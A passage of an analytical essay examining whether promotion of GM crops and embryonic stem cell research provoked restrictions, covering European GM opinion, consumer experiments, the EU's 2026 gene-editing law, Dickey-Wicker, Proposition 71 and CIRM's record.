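Americans ate the same soybeans, also without labels, and gained as little from them. In *Worlds Apart?* (1999), the social psychologist George Gaskell and colleagues compared a European survey from 1996 with an American one taken about a year later. Majorities in both places supported genetically engineered medicines, but Europeans were much less willing to accept GM food. Europeans did no worse on questions about basic biology, so a shortage of facts does not explain the difference. But more of them believed alarming things about GM food, for example that eating it could alter a person's own genes. They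 also had much less trust in its regulators.

Europeans were already warier at the time of the European survey in autumn 1996, when the first soybeans were arriving and long before Monsanto advertised in Britain.

Mad cow disease is the usual explanation for British opposition to GM food. Ministers had assured people for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they admitted that the disease had probably spread to humans. Roundup Ready soy arrived a few months later. Greenberg, Monsanto's pollster, told the company that the British had clearly not recovered their faith in the food safety system. In his focus groups, support for a seed fell when people heard that British food safety agencies had approved it. His reports do not look like flattery, because he also told Monsanto that it had badly mismanaged the introduction of GM food.

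Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace's British campaign, disagreed. In Reuters Events' *Monsanto was hit by a negative media frenzy in the UK*, he argues that unease about industrial food had been building for a decade, and that explaining the opposition by mad cow disease wrongly treats Europe as if it were Britain. He also dismisses Monsanto's advertising as a cause, and says that Greenpeace won because it was right. He had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, but his point about Britain has some force. The EU's Eurobarometer opinion surveys found that support for GM food fell in most member countries between 1996 and 1999, and that Greece became the most hostile. Greece had no known case of mad cow disease at the time, and few Greeks are likely to have seen the advertisements in British newspapers.

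Farm politics and the fear of losing local food traditions may explain more on the continent. Monsanto's executives were already worried about Europe's politically powerful farmers in the 1980s. In PBS's *Jeremy Rifkin*, an August 2000 interview, Rifkin put less weight on the 1992 policy than on Europeans' attachment to regional food, which he thought Americans lacked. He said people who felt they were losing control of their lives at least wanted to control their diet, and that Monsanto came in "heavy and fast." The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* connects the European Commission's change of position in late 1998 with the Greens' entry into the German government. A scandal over poisoned chicken feed in Belgium broke only weeks before the ministers met in Luxembourg.

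The press is a weaker explanation for the start of the backlash. A report for the UK Parliament identified newspapers that were openly campaigning on GM food in February 1999. They wrote about Monsanto, leaked documents, and the scientist Árpád Pusztai, who had said that GM potatoes harmed rats. British opinion of GM food had been worsening for more than a year by then. Their campaigns may well have added to the pressure on ministers that spring.

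Another reason, according to Specter's article, is that shoppers could see no benefit to themselves. The economist Michael Lipton told him that Monsanto might have avoided all its problems if it had offered an egg with no cholesterol. Americans had no such product either, so this cannot explain why the two continents reacted differently, but it helps to explain why worried Europeans saw no reason to take a risk.

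In the Netherlands and Switzerland, better promotion seems to have made debate calmer without preventing restriction. *Selling a Revolution* (Holder, 1999), a campaigner's talk, describes how Monsanto worked quietly in the Netherlands. It hired a consultancy with a partner who had once worked for Friends of the Earth. A trade board that it had helped to set up took Dutch officials to St. Louis in 1995. The consultancy also briefed journalists six months before the soybeans arrived, so that they would be bored with the story by the time anyone protested. Public debate stayed muted, but the Dutch government signed one of the declarations of June 1999. In Switzerland, companies stayed in the background while scientists, patients' groups and farmers' unions campaigned in the streets, and in June 1998 voters rejected restrictions on genetic engineering by two to one. But in 2005 they approved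 a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops, which parliament has extended several times.

Of these explanations, distrust of regulators best fits the difference between Europe and America. It also helps explain why the missing labels mattered so much more in Europe, since shoppers who don't trust the regulator need a label to avoid the product. Officials in Washington and executives in St. Louis dealt mostly with a public that trusted the FDA. When they took the same approach abroad, they asked Europeans to rely on authorities that had just been wrong about beef. Denying shoppers a choice was therefore a contributing cause of the European restrictions, and probably an important one. The case that the advertisements contributed is much weaker.

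Monsanto probably became the villain more because of its prominence. Melchett told Specter that the company was no worse than its competitor DuPont. He said DuPont could survive without GM crops but doubted that Monsanto could, which gave Greenpeace an opportunity it did not have with any other company.

### Golden Rice

Supporters of GM crops soon had a better example to promote. In January 2000 Ingo Potrykus, a Swiss-based plant scientist, and Peter Beyer of the University of Freiburg reported that they had added genes to rice so that its grains turned yellow with beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. More than a hundred million children were short of the vitamin, and many of them went blind or died of infections. The rice came from university scientists, and the benefit would go to the people who ate it.

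According to Fedoroff (2004), in *Mendel in the Kitchen*, Potrykus had worked on the rice partly to show his students, who kept complaining about his lectures on GM plants, that the technology could do some good. Charles Arntzen, a plant scientist at Cornell, claimed far more, telling Specter that the rice could relieve more suffering than any single medicine in history. Nobody had yet measured how much vitamin A a person would get from eating it. At about the same time, the industry began a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign promising that GM foods would bring enormous benefits to people all over the world.

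Greenpeace called golden rice "fool's gold." By a widely repeated estimate, an 11-year-old would have to eat 15 pounds of cooked rice a day to get enough vitamin A. Nina Fedoroff, a plant biologist who favours GM crops, thinks the figure came from Greenpeace. Robert Russell, a nutritionist at Tufts University, calculated that 200 grams, less than half a pound, would be enough. Fedoroff acknowledged that only a feeding trial could settle the question, and that a greenhouse could not grow enough rice for a large one. In 2005 scientists at the seed company Syngenta announced a version with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene, which suggests that critics had some reason to question the dose in the original.

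In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice. Greenpeace and a network of Filipino farmers went to court, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit until the developers could show that the rice was safe and met every legal requirement. The judges applied the same standard of precaution to a GM aubergine that makes its own insecticide, and stopped that too. Nobody had promoted the aubergine as a cure for blindness, so the ruling is weak evidence of a backlash against two decades of extravagant claims for Golden Rice.

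### Gene editing and the law of 2026

The EU has relaxed its rules for some gene-edited crops. Tools such as CRISPR can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing GM law covered plants made this way. On June 17, 2026, after eight years of argument, the EU adopted a separate law for these plants, Regulation 2026/1388, which divides them into two categories.

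| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change | Limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| Treatment | Much like a conventional plant, once authorities have checked that it qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation under the strict GM rules |

"NGT" stands for "new genomic techniques," the EU's term for gene editing and related methods. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, the rules will apply from the summer of 2028, two years after they enter into force.

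Supporters made large promises again. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) promised plants that resist pests and a changing climate, yield more and need fewer pesticides. Jessica Polfjärd, the member who steered the law through Parliament, called it a historic victory for Europe's farmers and spoke of competitiveness and food security. Some of the promised crops, such as low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize, are already on sale or in advanced development outside the EU.

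Their case differed from Monsanto's in other ways. They said that many edited plants were no different from what conventional breeding might produce, which makes the technology sound less revolutionary. They also contrasted gene editing with older genetic modification. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026), Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti repeat a comparison of CRISPR to a surgeon's scalpel and of earlier methods to a blacksmith's hammer. Support also came from many organisations rather than mainly from one American company. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 European farming and food organisations welcomed the result.

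They also gave up NGT-1 status for plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or make insecticide, which Parliament asked to exclude however small the genetic change. The industry had entered the market in the 1990s with those two traits. Regnault-Roger and colleagues, who support gene editing, list this exclusion among the law's remaining limits, along with unresolved questions about patents and the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microbes.

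It is hard to say how much the gentler argument mattered, because worries about drought, pesticides and competition from countries with looser rules had also grown since 1999, and the memory of mad cow disease had faded.

Opponents again complain that consumers are denied a choice. In EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), they accuse Parliament of abolishing minimum rights for consumers and plant breeders. Under the new law, seed companies must label NGT-1 seed, but shops need not label food made from it. Organic farmers may not use either category of NGT plant, so people who want to avoid gene-edited food will have to buy organic.

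## Experiments on promoting GM food to consumers

Monsanto's British advertisements appeared while opinion of GM food was already getting worse, so we cannot tell from the polls how much harm the advertisements did. Experimenters can avoid this problem by showing a message to a randomly chosen group and not to others. When researchers tried this on European shoppers in 1999, every message made people less likely to choose a GM product. But a balanced brochure put people off about as much as advertising did, so the harm may have come from raising the subject at all.

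### Beer, yoghurt and four messages

Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer reported the experiment in *The biotechnology communication paradox* (2003). It covered 1,650 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the UK. Scholderer's dissertation, *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe* (2004), describes the methods more fully.

The researchers based their messages on what real organisations planned to say. In autumn 1997 they had gathered 48 experts from companies, regulators, retailers, the media and campaign groups, and asked how each organisation meant to communicate about GM food. Most wanted to give people more information, because they thought negative attitudes came from a lack of it. This belief is the deficit model, so the experiment also partly tested that model.

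Interviewers stopped shoppers in malls in June and July 1999, as European governments were halting approvals. They turned away anyone who gave the most negative answer to all three opening questions about gene technology in food. The remaining shoppers each looked at four beers or four yoghurts, one of them genetically modified. The GM beer took less energy to brew and was cheap, and the GM yoghurt was fat-free and smooth without additives. Shoppers ranked the four products but did not taste or pay for them.

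A control group saw only the labelled products. Other groups also received a glossy brochure with the arguments for and against GM food, a sheet about the GM beer or yoghurt, or one of two advertisements. Grunert's *Consumer acceptance of genetically modified food products in Europe* reproduces the beer advertisements. One appealed to people who like new things and invited them to "step into a new era." The other appealed to social values with the line "Talk won't benefit the environment - genetic modification will." Only Danes and Germans saw the advertisements, according to *Communicating about the risks and benefits of genetically modified foods*, a 2000 working paper by Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues.

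None of the messages changed attitudes to GM food, but all of them changed what people chose.

| What shoppers saw | Share who ranked the GM product first | Fall relative to no message |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 20.3% | |
| Social values advertisement | 15.0% | 26% |
| Balanced brochure | 14.0% | 31% |
| Product information | 14.0% | 31% |
| Innovativeness advertisement | 13.3% | 34% |

People choosing at random would have picked the GM product 25% of the time, so the control group, at 20.3%, already avoided it slightly. That group had only about 200 people, so roughly 41 of them chose the GM product, compared with the 28 who would have chosen it at the 14% rate. The effect was statistically significant, but it depends on a difference of about 13 people, and the gaps between the four messages are too small to rank them.

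The brochure is the most important evidence on the charge against promoters. It gave both sides' arguments and explained what each side stood to gain, so it was not promotion in the ordinary sense. A company that replaced its promotional claims with a fair account of the controversy might therefore have lost just as many customers.

### Attitude activation

Scholderer and Frewer explained the result as attitude activation, meaning that the messages reminded shoppers of doubts they already had. The average shopper was mildly negative about gene technology in food, at about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. If they are right, a message should raise sales among people who already like GM food by reminding them that they like it.

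People don't always think about their views on GM food when they shop. In the Canadian study *The influence of GMO media strategies on public perceptions of CRISPR*, only 4.5% of participants ranked "non-GMO" as an important factor when buying food.

Direct evidence of activation is harder to find. Scholderer later looked for it in the data on 1,405 of the shoppers. If the messages had activated people's attitudes, their views of the technology, its benefits and its risks should have fitted together more closely than in the control group. They did not. The only difference was that people who had read a message gave slightly more erratic answers.

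One reason he suggests is that everyone had answered questions about gene technology before seeing the products, which may have activated the control group's attitudes too. That would explain why this test did not support the theory, but it would also weaken the theory as an explanation of the choices, because if the questions had already reminded everyone of their doubts, activation cannot easily explain why the people who then read a message avoided the GM product more.

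Frewer and colleagues' working paper also concludes that a GM label is unlikely to activate attitudes by itself. That may be right, but the experiment had no unlabelled group for comparison.

Another possibility is that people argue with what they read. Scholderer describes an experiment by Peters (1998), who gave 400 Germans newspaper articles and television features about gene technology and had them think aloud. They voiced many more negative thoughts than positive ones, and the more favourable the report, the more negative thoughts it drew. Positive thoughts affected attitudes more strongly than negative ones, but there were too few of them to change attitudes overall.

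The advertisements did not do clearly worse than the balanced brochure in 1999, but they should have if arguing back explained people's choices. Peters also used journalists' reports rather than company advertising. His result is a good reason to doubt that more praise will persuade people, but it does not explain why the balanced brochure reduced sales.

### Trust as cause or effect

Promoters often assume that people would accept a technology if they heard about it from someone they trusted. The 1999 researchers tested this by randomly attributing the brochure and the product sheet to a fictitious industry association, a fictitious consumer association or the European Commission.

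Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, analysed the answers of the same 1,405 shoppers. The supposed source of the message made very little difference to their attitudes. People who already favoured GM food tended to trust the source, whoever it was, and people who disliked GM food tended not to. Frewer and colleagues concluded that attitudes shaped trust in the source, not the other way round.

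Scholderer went further and concluded that a respected consumer group could lose its credibility by endorsing GM food. The evidence for this is only modest. Depending on the country, people's earlier attitudes explained 3% to 8% of the variation in how expert or trustworthy they found the source, and the identity of the source explained 2% to 5%. In Denmark attitudes explained four times as much of the variation as the source did, but in Italy they explained no more. (The dissertation also gives an average of 10% for the effect of attitudes on trustworthiness, which is probably an error because it is higher than the figure for any of the four countries.) Nobody measured trust before people read the message, so the experiment cannot show that an endorsement reduced it.

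Attitudes and trust may also share a cause. For example, someone who dislikes large companies might both oppose GM food and distrust an industry leaflet. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because the researchers could assign sources at random but not attitudes.

These results are probably compatible with the idea that distrust of regulators helped turn Europeans against GM food. The experiment tested whether a name on a leaflet could change someone's mind in a few minutes, whereas British ministers had spent years giving assurances about beef that turned out to be wrong. Scholderer himself argues that people derive their view of GM food from broader attitudes to nature, technology and the institutions that regulate food. Long-standing distrust of those institutions could therefore turn people against GM food, and their dislike of it could then make them distrust a particular messenger.

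Trust may also affect what people buy without changing their attitudes. The working paper reports that shoppers given the product sheet were more likely to choose the GM product if they thought the source honest, while those given the balanced brochure were more likely to choose it if they thought the source dishonest. This difference is hard to explain, so neither finding is a good basis for a campaign.

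*Understanding Acceptance of Genome-Edited Crops and Foods* (2026) surveyed 815 Italian adults. Those who trusted science more had more favorable attitudes to genome editing, and people with more favorable attitudes were more willing to buy genome-edited food. But among people with similar attitudes, those who trusted science more were slightly less willing to buy it. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether trust or attitude came first.

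### Tasting the product

Because messages had failed, Scholderer had people taste food instead. In 2000, 746 people in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden tasted and rated eight cheeses. Three weeks later they returned and tasted two more samples, one of which was the type they had liked best. Some read that this cheese was made with a genetically modified starter culture, the bacteria that turn milk into cheese. Others read this and also that it had a third of the usual fat. A control group saw only a code number. None of the cheese was genetically modified, and the researchers told everyone so afterwards.

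Both groups who believed they had eaten GM cheese rated gene technology in food more favourably than the control group, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Opinions of GM food depended a little less on general views about nature and technology in the group that also heard the cheese was lower in fat, and slightly more in the group that wasn't told of this health benefit.

This is the dissertation's most encouraging result for promoters, though the control group had only 86 people and participants answered the questionnaire straight after the tasting. It fits the early success of the cheap, clearly labelled tomato purée in British supermarkets. In both cases people had an actual product that offered them a benefit, and they knew it was genetically modified.

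Scholderer suggested that companies hand out free samples in shops. He also thought that if manufacturers and supermarkets launched many GM products together, protesters would find it harder to single one out. The cheese experiment does not support this second idea, and the history of GM soya, which shoppers could hardly avoid, is evidence against it.

### Shoppers and campaigners

A fall from 20% to 14% in a choice between yoghurts is a loss of sales, but a ban requires people to organise and governments to act. The participants read their messages alone, without campaigners answering the advertisements or newspapers taking sides. Interviewers had also turned away the most hostile shoppers, who were the most likely to join a campaign. Promotion could therefore do more political damage than the experiment suggests, by giving a small group something to campaign against. It could also do less,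 since most people who avoid a yoghurt take no political action against it.

The experiment also came too late to show how people first form opinions of GM food. By the summer of 1999, European shoppers had heard years of argument about it. Frewer and colleagues expected their results to apply only where people already had settled attitudes, and thought that information might work differently elsewhere. People who have never heard of a technology have no attitude to activate, and the first message they see may help to create one. Monsanto's managers faced a public like that in the 1980s, when they were choosing their first product, and these experiments cannot show whether a bolder or humbler campaign would have served them better.

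### Newer experiments and gene editing

No later experiment seems to have repeated the 1999 choice test closely, but some researchers have since improved attitudes to GM food. For *Tailored communication changes consumers' attitudes and product preferences for genetically modified food* (2021), Sleboda and Lagerkvist surveyed Swedes twice in 2018 about a GM potato. People who saw little risk in gene technology read about the potato's benefits, and people who saw a lot of risk read that it was less dangerous than they might think. Half of each group got strong arguments, which explained how the potato achieved this, and half got bare assertions.

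Strong arguments raised attitudes by five to six points on a 100-point scale, even among people who started out negative. Weak arguments made no significant difference, and attitudes in the control group fell by about four points. Preferences for GM potatoes also improved after strong arguments. However, more than half of the original participants did not complete the second survey. Everyone who received a message got one that suited their existing views, so we can't tell whether the tailoring helped.

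At least one of the 1999 messages gave good arguments. The sheet about the GM beer explained how the modified yeast saved energy and why no foreign genetic material would survive in the bottle, but it still made people less likely to choose the beer. The Swedish study took place almost twenty years later, when the controversy was less intense, and this may have mattered as much as the quality of the arguments.

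*Public acceptance for genetic engineering techniques* (Selvaggi, Yagi and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,000 Italians what they would pay for five genetically engineered foods. Everyone learned what the engineering had done, such as keeping bananas from browning. Half also read a sentence about why that was good, such as that it reduced food waste.

| Food and added benefit | Average price per kilogram without the sentence | With it |
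|---|---|---|
| Bananas, less food waste | €0.30 | €0.69 |
| Wheat, more food security | €0.35 | €0.81 |
| Tomatoes, less environmental impact | €0.70 | €1.00 |
| Rice, less stress from climate change | €0.75 | €1.02 |
| Potatoes, greater safety | €0.91 | €1.19 |

Only the results for bananas and wheat were statistically significant by the usual standard. The prices were hypothetical, and the analysis left out some of the firmest refusers after they had read the descriptions. If the extra sentence led some people to refuse altogether, leaving them out would make that sentence look more persuasive than it was.

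Even if we accept these results, they do not contradict those of 1999. Selvaggi and colleagues asked participants to value a GM banana without offering them an ordinary one, whereas Scholderer and Frewer offered the GM product alongside three conventional ones. A shopper who now values the GM banana at 69 cents instead of 30 may still buy the ordinary one beside it. The control groups also differed. The Italian control group had read about genetic engineering and at least one useful trait, so that study compared two messages, while the 1999 control group had read no message. Mentioning a benefit can make a message about GM food more persuasive even if people would buy more GM food after reading no message.

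The Center for Food Integrity's *Research Reveals What Drives Consumer Acceptance of Gene Editing in Food* reports that people became more willing to buy gene-edited pork, eggs, tomatoes and bananas after learning why and how the editing is done. The Center exists to help the American food industry win trust, and it ran the study with a food trade association, so it had an interest in the result. In FoodNavigator-USA's *Consumers embrace gene-edited foods when brands focus on value, not science* (2025), the Center's Charlie Arnot advises companies to talk about benefits, because "if we start talking about the technology, then people are interested in the technology."

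Arnot's advice would make sense if activation were the problem, but the 1999 experiment did not test it, because all its messages discussed the technology. Even the advertisements mentioned biotechnology in their opening lines. A company that follows the advice also risks looking as if it has something to hide, which was part of the problem with unlabelled soya.

Gene-edited food may be easier to sell than GM food. Asioli (2026), in *Consumer Preferences for Gene‐Edited Foods*, reviewed 74 consumer studies and found that people generally prefer it, though this varies with the product and the setting. In Switzerland, Bearth and Fischer (2026) told 965 people about potato blight, including its part in the Irish famine, and then described one way of fighting it. Calling a method "gene technology" or "genome editing" made no difference to how people rated it, though. Participants found potatoes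 with edited or transferred genes about as acceptable as potatoes sprayed with fungicide.

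## Embryonic stem cells: restriction that came before the promises

Congress first restricted research on human embryonic stem cells in January 1996, nearly three years before anyone grew the cells, so promises about them cannot have caused that restriction. The best-known promises came in 2004, when Democrats and Californian campaigners told voters that the cells might soon cure paralysis, diabetes and Parkinson's disease. Most of what they predicted had not happened by 2026. But they were arguing against limits that already existed, and their promises seem to have won more support than they lost.

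### The cells and the embryo

About five days after fertilisation, a human embryo is a hollow ball of one or two hundred cells. The outer layer would form the placenta, and a small clump inside would form the body. Scientists obtain embryonic stem cells by removing this clump, which usually destroys the embryo, and growing it in a dish. The cells can keep dividing for years as a "line" that many laboratories share. Because they can turn into any tissue, doctors could in principle use them to replace cells a patient has lost, such as the neurons that die in Parkinson's disease.

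Most of the embryos come from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) clinics, where couples often end up with more than they need. The journalist Gareth Cook described how one Boston clinic sent interested couples a four-page consent form for research at Harvard. Douglas Melton, who led the research, had given up studying frogs after his baby son developed diabetes.

People who believe that human life deserves full protection from conception see the procedure as killing one human being to help others. Supporters reply that clinics would discard the spare embryos anyway, and that a ball of cells with no nervous system cannot suffer. Opponents answer that doctors may not perform fatal experiments even on people who are about to die. The New Atlantis, a journal critical of embryo research, added that if embryos lack protection because they have no brain or thoughts, people who have lost some of those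 capacities might lose protection too. A supporter can answer that such people have had a life and interests of their own, which an embryo has never had.

How well the cells work matters little to people firmly on either side. Someone who thinks the procedure is killing would object even if it cured Parkinson's. Promises of cures could really only change the minds of people with mild doubts, which a large enough benefit might outweigh.

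### The order of events

In 1994 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, recommended paying for some work on human embryos. It mentioned stem cells as one possible result, but few people outside the field had heard of them. After Republicans won control of Congress that November, two of them, Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, attached a ban on such funding to a spending bill. Congress has renewed the ban every year since.

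| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | The Dickey-Wicker Amendment bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos |
| November 1998 | James Thomson, at the University of Wisconsin, reports the first human embryonic stem cell lines, made with private money |
| August 2000 | The Clinton administration issues rules for funding work on the cells, though not their extraction, but awards no grants |
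| August 2001 | President George W. Bush limits funding to lines that already exist |
| November 2004 | Bush is re-elected, and California votes to fund the research itself |
| July 2006 and June 2007 | Bush vetoes two bills to fund work on newer lines |
| March 2009 | President Obama lifts Bush's limit, but the 1996 ban stays |
| January 2026 | NIH stops considering new lines, though researchers may still use the 503 it has approved |

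None of these federal limits outlawed the research. A company or a private foundation could pay for it throughout.

Bush's 2001 decision did come after nearly three years of hopeful talk about the cells, so it passes the hoop test. But the reason he gave for the limits was the destruction of embryos, and he said he would fund research only on cell lines "where the life and death decision has already been made." He cited the cells' medical promise as a reason to fund some of the research. Without that promise, a president who opposed abortion might well have funded none of it. His policy was stricter than Clinton's unused rules, but it led to the first federal grants for work on the cells.

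Restriction also influenced promotion. Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian law professor who studies exaggerated scientific claims, told KQED's *Stem Cells Where Science Hope and Hype Meet* that supporters "had to make bold statements" to counter people who wanted strict laws. He said such language appeared in the popular press from the late 1990s. His account fits events in California, where campaigners asked for state money because Bush had limited federal money.

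In 2010 a federal judge briefly halted all funding for the research after two scientists argued that it violated the 1996 amendment. Opponents could still use that law, which was written before the cells had been isolated, regardless of what anyone had promised since. An appeals court reversed the decision the following year.

### Britain and Germany

Britain decided how to control embryo research before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed in 1984 that scientists should need a licence and keep no embryo beyond 14 days. Parliament adopted both rules in 1990 and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to issue the licences. In 2001 Parliament extended the permitted purposes to research on serious disease, which covered stem cells. The regulator granted its first licence to create cloned human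 embryos for stem cell research in August 2004, while American politicians were still arguing about funding.

Britain had its own political fight over embryo research, and supporters of the research made promises there too. In 1985 members of parliament voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have ended the research, but the bill failed for lack of time. Scientists and patients' families then founded a campaign called Progress, which told politicians that the research could spare families from inherited disease. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for such diseases. Members backed research by 364 to 193.

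British scientists also promoted embryo research heavily, but they got a permissive law. They had a nearly finished result to show, and their promises were narrower than those Americans would make in 2004. The licensing system probably also helped, because it gave people with mild doubts a limit they could accept. In the United States, the federal government withheld money and left private laboratories largely alone, which satisfied neither side. Britain also had no large political party organised against abortion, which may explain more of the difference than the promises or the licences.

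In 1990, Germany made it a crime to use an embryo for anything except its own survival. This was eight years before Thomson isolated human embryonic stem cells, and nobody had yet promoted them to the German public. The country's memory of Nazi medicine was a major reason for the law.

### The promises of 2004

Ron Reagan spoke at the Democratic convention in July (PBS NewsHour, *Ron Reagan Jr. calling on people to support to stem cell research*). His father, the former president, had died of Alzheimer's disease in June. Reagan asked viewers to imagine having Parkinson's disease "ten or so years from now." A doctor would take a few of their skin cells, put the nucleus of one into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, and grow stem cells with the patient's DNA. Neurons made from these cells would replace the ones the disease had killed. "In other words, you're cured," he said. He also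 spoke of a "personal biological repair kit" waiting at the hospital.

He was describing cloning, though he never used the word. He told viewers that no fetuses would be created or destroyed, which was true, but the method creates and destroys an embryo. The New Atlantis pointed this out and asked where all the eggs would come from. It also raised a medical problem with one of his main examples, a girl with juvenile diabetes. Her immune system had destroyed her own insulin-producing cells and would probably attack identical replacements.

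His prediction was wrong about the date, but not about everything. No such treatment existed by 2014, and scientists in Oregon had first made human stem cells by cloning only the year before. But PET's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026) lists late-stage American trials of treatments made from embryonic stem cells for Parkinson's and type 1 diabetes. These treatments use existing cell lines, so they don't require cloning for each patient.

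John Edwards, the Democratic candidate for vice president, went further in October 2004. The actor Christopher Reeve, who had played Superman and was paralysed from the neck down, had just died. Edwards told a rally in Iowa that if the country did the work it would do under John Kerry, "people like Christopher Reeve are going to walk." Media Matters later objected when a commentator, Kopel, said Edwards had promised that Reeve himself would walk. The correction is fair, but Edwards had still made a prediction that nobody could support.

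Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate and a heart surgeon, called the remarks "crass" and "shameful," according to BreakingNews.ie. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had been paralysed as a medical student, was angrier. In *Stem cell rhetoric is shameful, cruel*, published in the Butler Eagle, he wrote that a cure for spinal injury might take a generation and might not involve stem cells at all. He had spent years advising newly injured people to build a life without counting on a cure, and thought promises like this one undermined that advice.

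Krauthammer also accused Kerry of inventing a "ban" on stem cell research. Kerry's *Radio Address to the Nation* (2004) called Bush's policy "a ban on federal funding for stem cell research." Bush had allowed funding for more than twenty lines, so the Democrats were exaggerating the restriction as well as the cures.

Alzheimer's disease was the clearest case of a promise that specialists did not believe. Nancy Reagan's support for stem cell research had linked it to the disease in people's minds, and a Kerry advertisement transcribed in the Los Angeles Times' *Ad watch* (2004) listed Alzheimer's among the illnesses that stem cells might cure. But that June, Harding's *Stem cells for Alzheimer's?* reported that most researchers thought a transplant was highly unlikely even to treat the disease, because the damage is so widespread. Asked why the idea persisted, Ronald McKay, a stem cell scientist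 at NIH, said, "People need a fairy tale" (Washington Examiner, *Of Stem Cells and Fairy Tales*). Stephen Minger, a British stem cell scientist, blamed American politics. In Discover's *Richard Doerflinger on Stem Cells and Cloning*, an opponent of the research said that patient groups must have known what the scientists thought and had chosen to ignore it.

Jason Pontin, the editor of Technology Review, supported the research but thought both sides were misleading people. In the magazine's *Christopher Reeve and the Politics of Stem Cells* (2004), he explained that the cells might in theory treat an injury like Reeve's, but that no one had yet treated a person with them. He thought that for now they were mainly useful for studying disease.

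### Proposition 71

In California, supporters of Proposition 71 asked voters to let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, which would cost about $6 billion to repay with interest. According to The Irish Times' *Reeve Shown in Calif. Stem Cell Campaign Ad*, supporters had spent more than $27 million by late October, about a hundred times as much as opponents.

In one television advertisement, the actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, said that the research "could save the life of someone you love." The Los Angeles Times' *Did the California stem cell program promise miracle cures?* (2012) quotes blunter versions, in which Fox urged people to vote yes "and save the life of someone you love" and a patients' advocate said that Proposition 71 would save more lives than she could count. Reeve, in a recording made shortly before his death, said that stem cells had "already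 cured paralysis in animals," though researchers had restored only some movement to injured rodents.

The measure passed by 59% to 41%. Kerry won about 54% in the state on the same day, so it probably attracted some of Bush's voters, helped by an endorsement from the Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger. Opponents could hardly afford to advertise, so the vote does not show how persuasive the promises would have been if voters had heard more of the case against them.

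The new agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), has been judged against the campaign's claims. Allday and Palomino (2018) investigated its record for the San Francisco Chronicle in *Lofty promises, limited results*, and BioEdge quotes their list of the campaign's promises.

| Promise in 2004 | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Treatments could benefit nearly half of California's families | One approved treatment, for a disease that affects about one person in a million |
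| New therapies could emerge within a few years | The first approval came after 21 years |
| The state could get back more than seven times its investment | No such return. CIRM counts $24.4 billion of later outside investment in its projects, but that money did not go to the state |

The approved treatment is Kresladi, for children whose immune systems cannot fight infection. CIRM's *First therapy funded by California taxpayer dollars is approved* (2026) reports that doctors correct a faulty gene in the child's own blood-forming stem cells, and that all nine children in the trial were alive a year later. CIRM had spent $5.9 million on the treatment. It uses no embryonic cells, so Bush's policy would not have prevented federal funding for it.

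The agency has done much more than produce one treatment. According to CIRM's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), by June 2025 the agency had awarded $4.6 billion and supported 116 clinical trials with more than 4,300 participants. The first, in 2011, tested cells made from embryonic stem cells in people with spinal injuries. In a later, small trial of the same cells, some participants regained some use of their arms and hands, but none walked. A gene therapy for another immune disorder has worked in nearly all of the 62 children treated. Capitol Weekly's *Kudos, criticism mark California stem cell agency as it turns 20* reports that the company holding the licence dropped the therapy in favour of more profitable products. The agency's record is reasonable for a research funder and looks poor mainly in comparison with what the campaign led voters to expect.

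In 2012 CIRM's president and chairman denied that any advertisement had promised "miraculous cures." A few years later its spokesman, Kevin McCormack, agreed with critics that the advertising had overpromised, and told KQED that people kept asking him where the cures were. Marcy Darnovsky had opposed Proposition 71 partly because of the exaggerated claims, even though her group supports stem cell research, according to KFF Health News' *Despite Failed Promises, Stem Cell Advocates Again Want Taxpayers To Pony Up*.

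When the money ran low in 2020, CIRM asked voters for another $5.5 billion. A former member of its board opposed the request, partly because no treatment had reached the market. The measure passed with 51% of the vote, eight points less than in 2004. Disappointment may explain some of the fall, but Bush's limit had also ended by then, the state was in a recession, and critics had long complained that institutions represented on CIRM's board received much of its money. The agency survived, and in June 2026 it approved the largest annual research budget in its history, $662 million.

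### What happened to opinion

Support for the research grew during the years when the promises were loudest. Each May, Gallup asks Americans whether medical research using stem cells from human embryos is morally acceptable. The share who said it was rose from 52% in 2002 to 54% in 2004, before the conventions, then to 60% in 2005 and 64% in 2007. Over the same five years, the share who called it morally wrong fell from 39% to 30%. The Pew Research Center asked whether it was more important to seek cures or to protect embryos. The share choosing cures rose from 43% in March 2002 to 52% in August 2004 and 56% that December.

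The share of opponents shrank, so the promises don't appear to have hardened opposition across the country. But they may not have caused the rise in support either, because President Reagan's death and his widow's appeal brought stem cell research a great deal of sympathetic coverage in the same months.

The gains in support were uneven. In Pew's surveys, only about a third of white evangelical Protestants put finding cures ahead of protecting embryos, regardless of what politicians said. In 2007, about six in ten Democrats did so, compared with fewer than half of Republicans. Overall support in the surveys fell to 51% that year.

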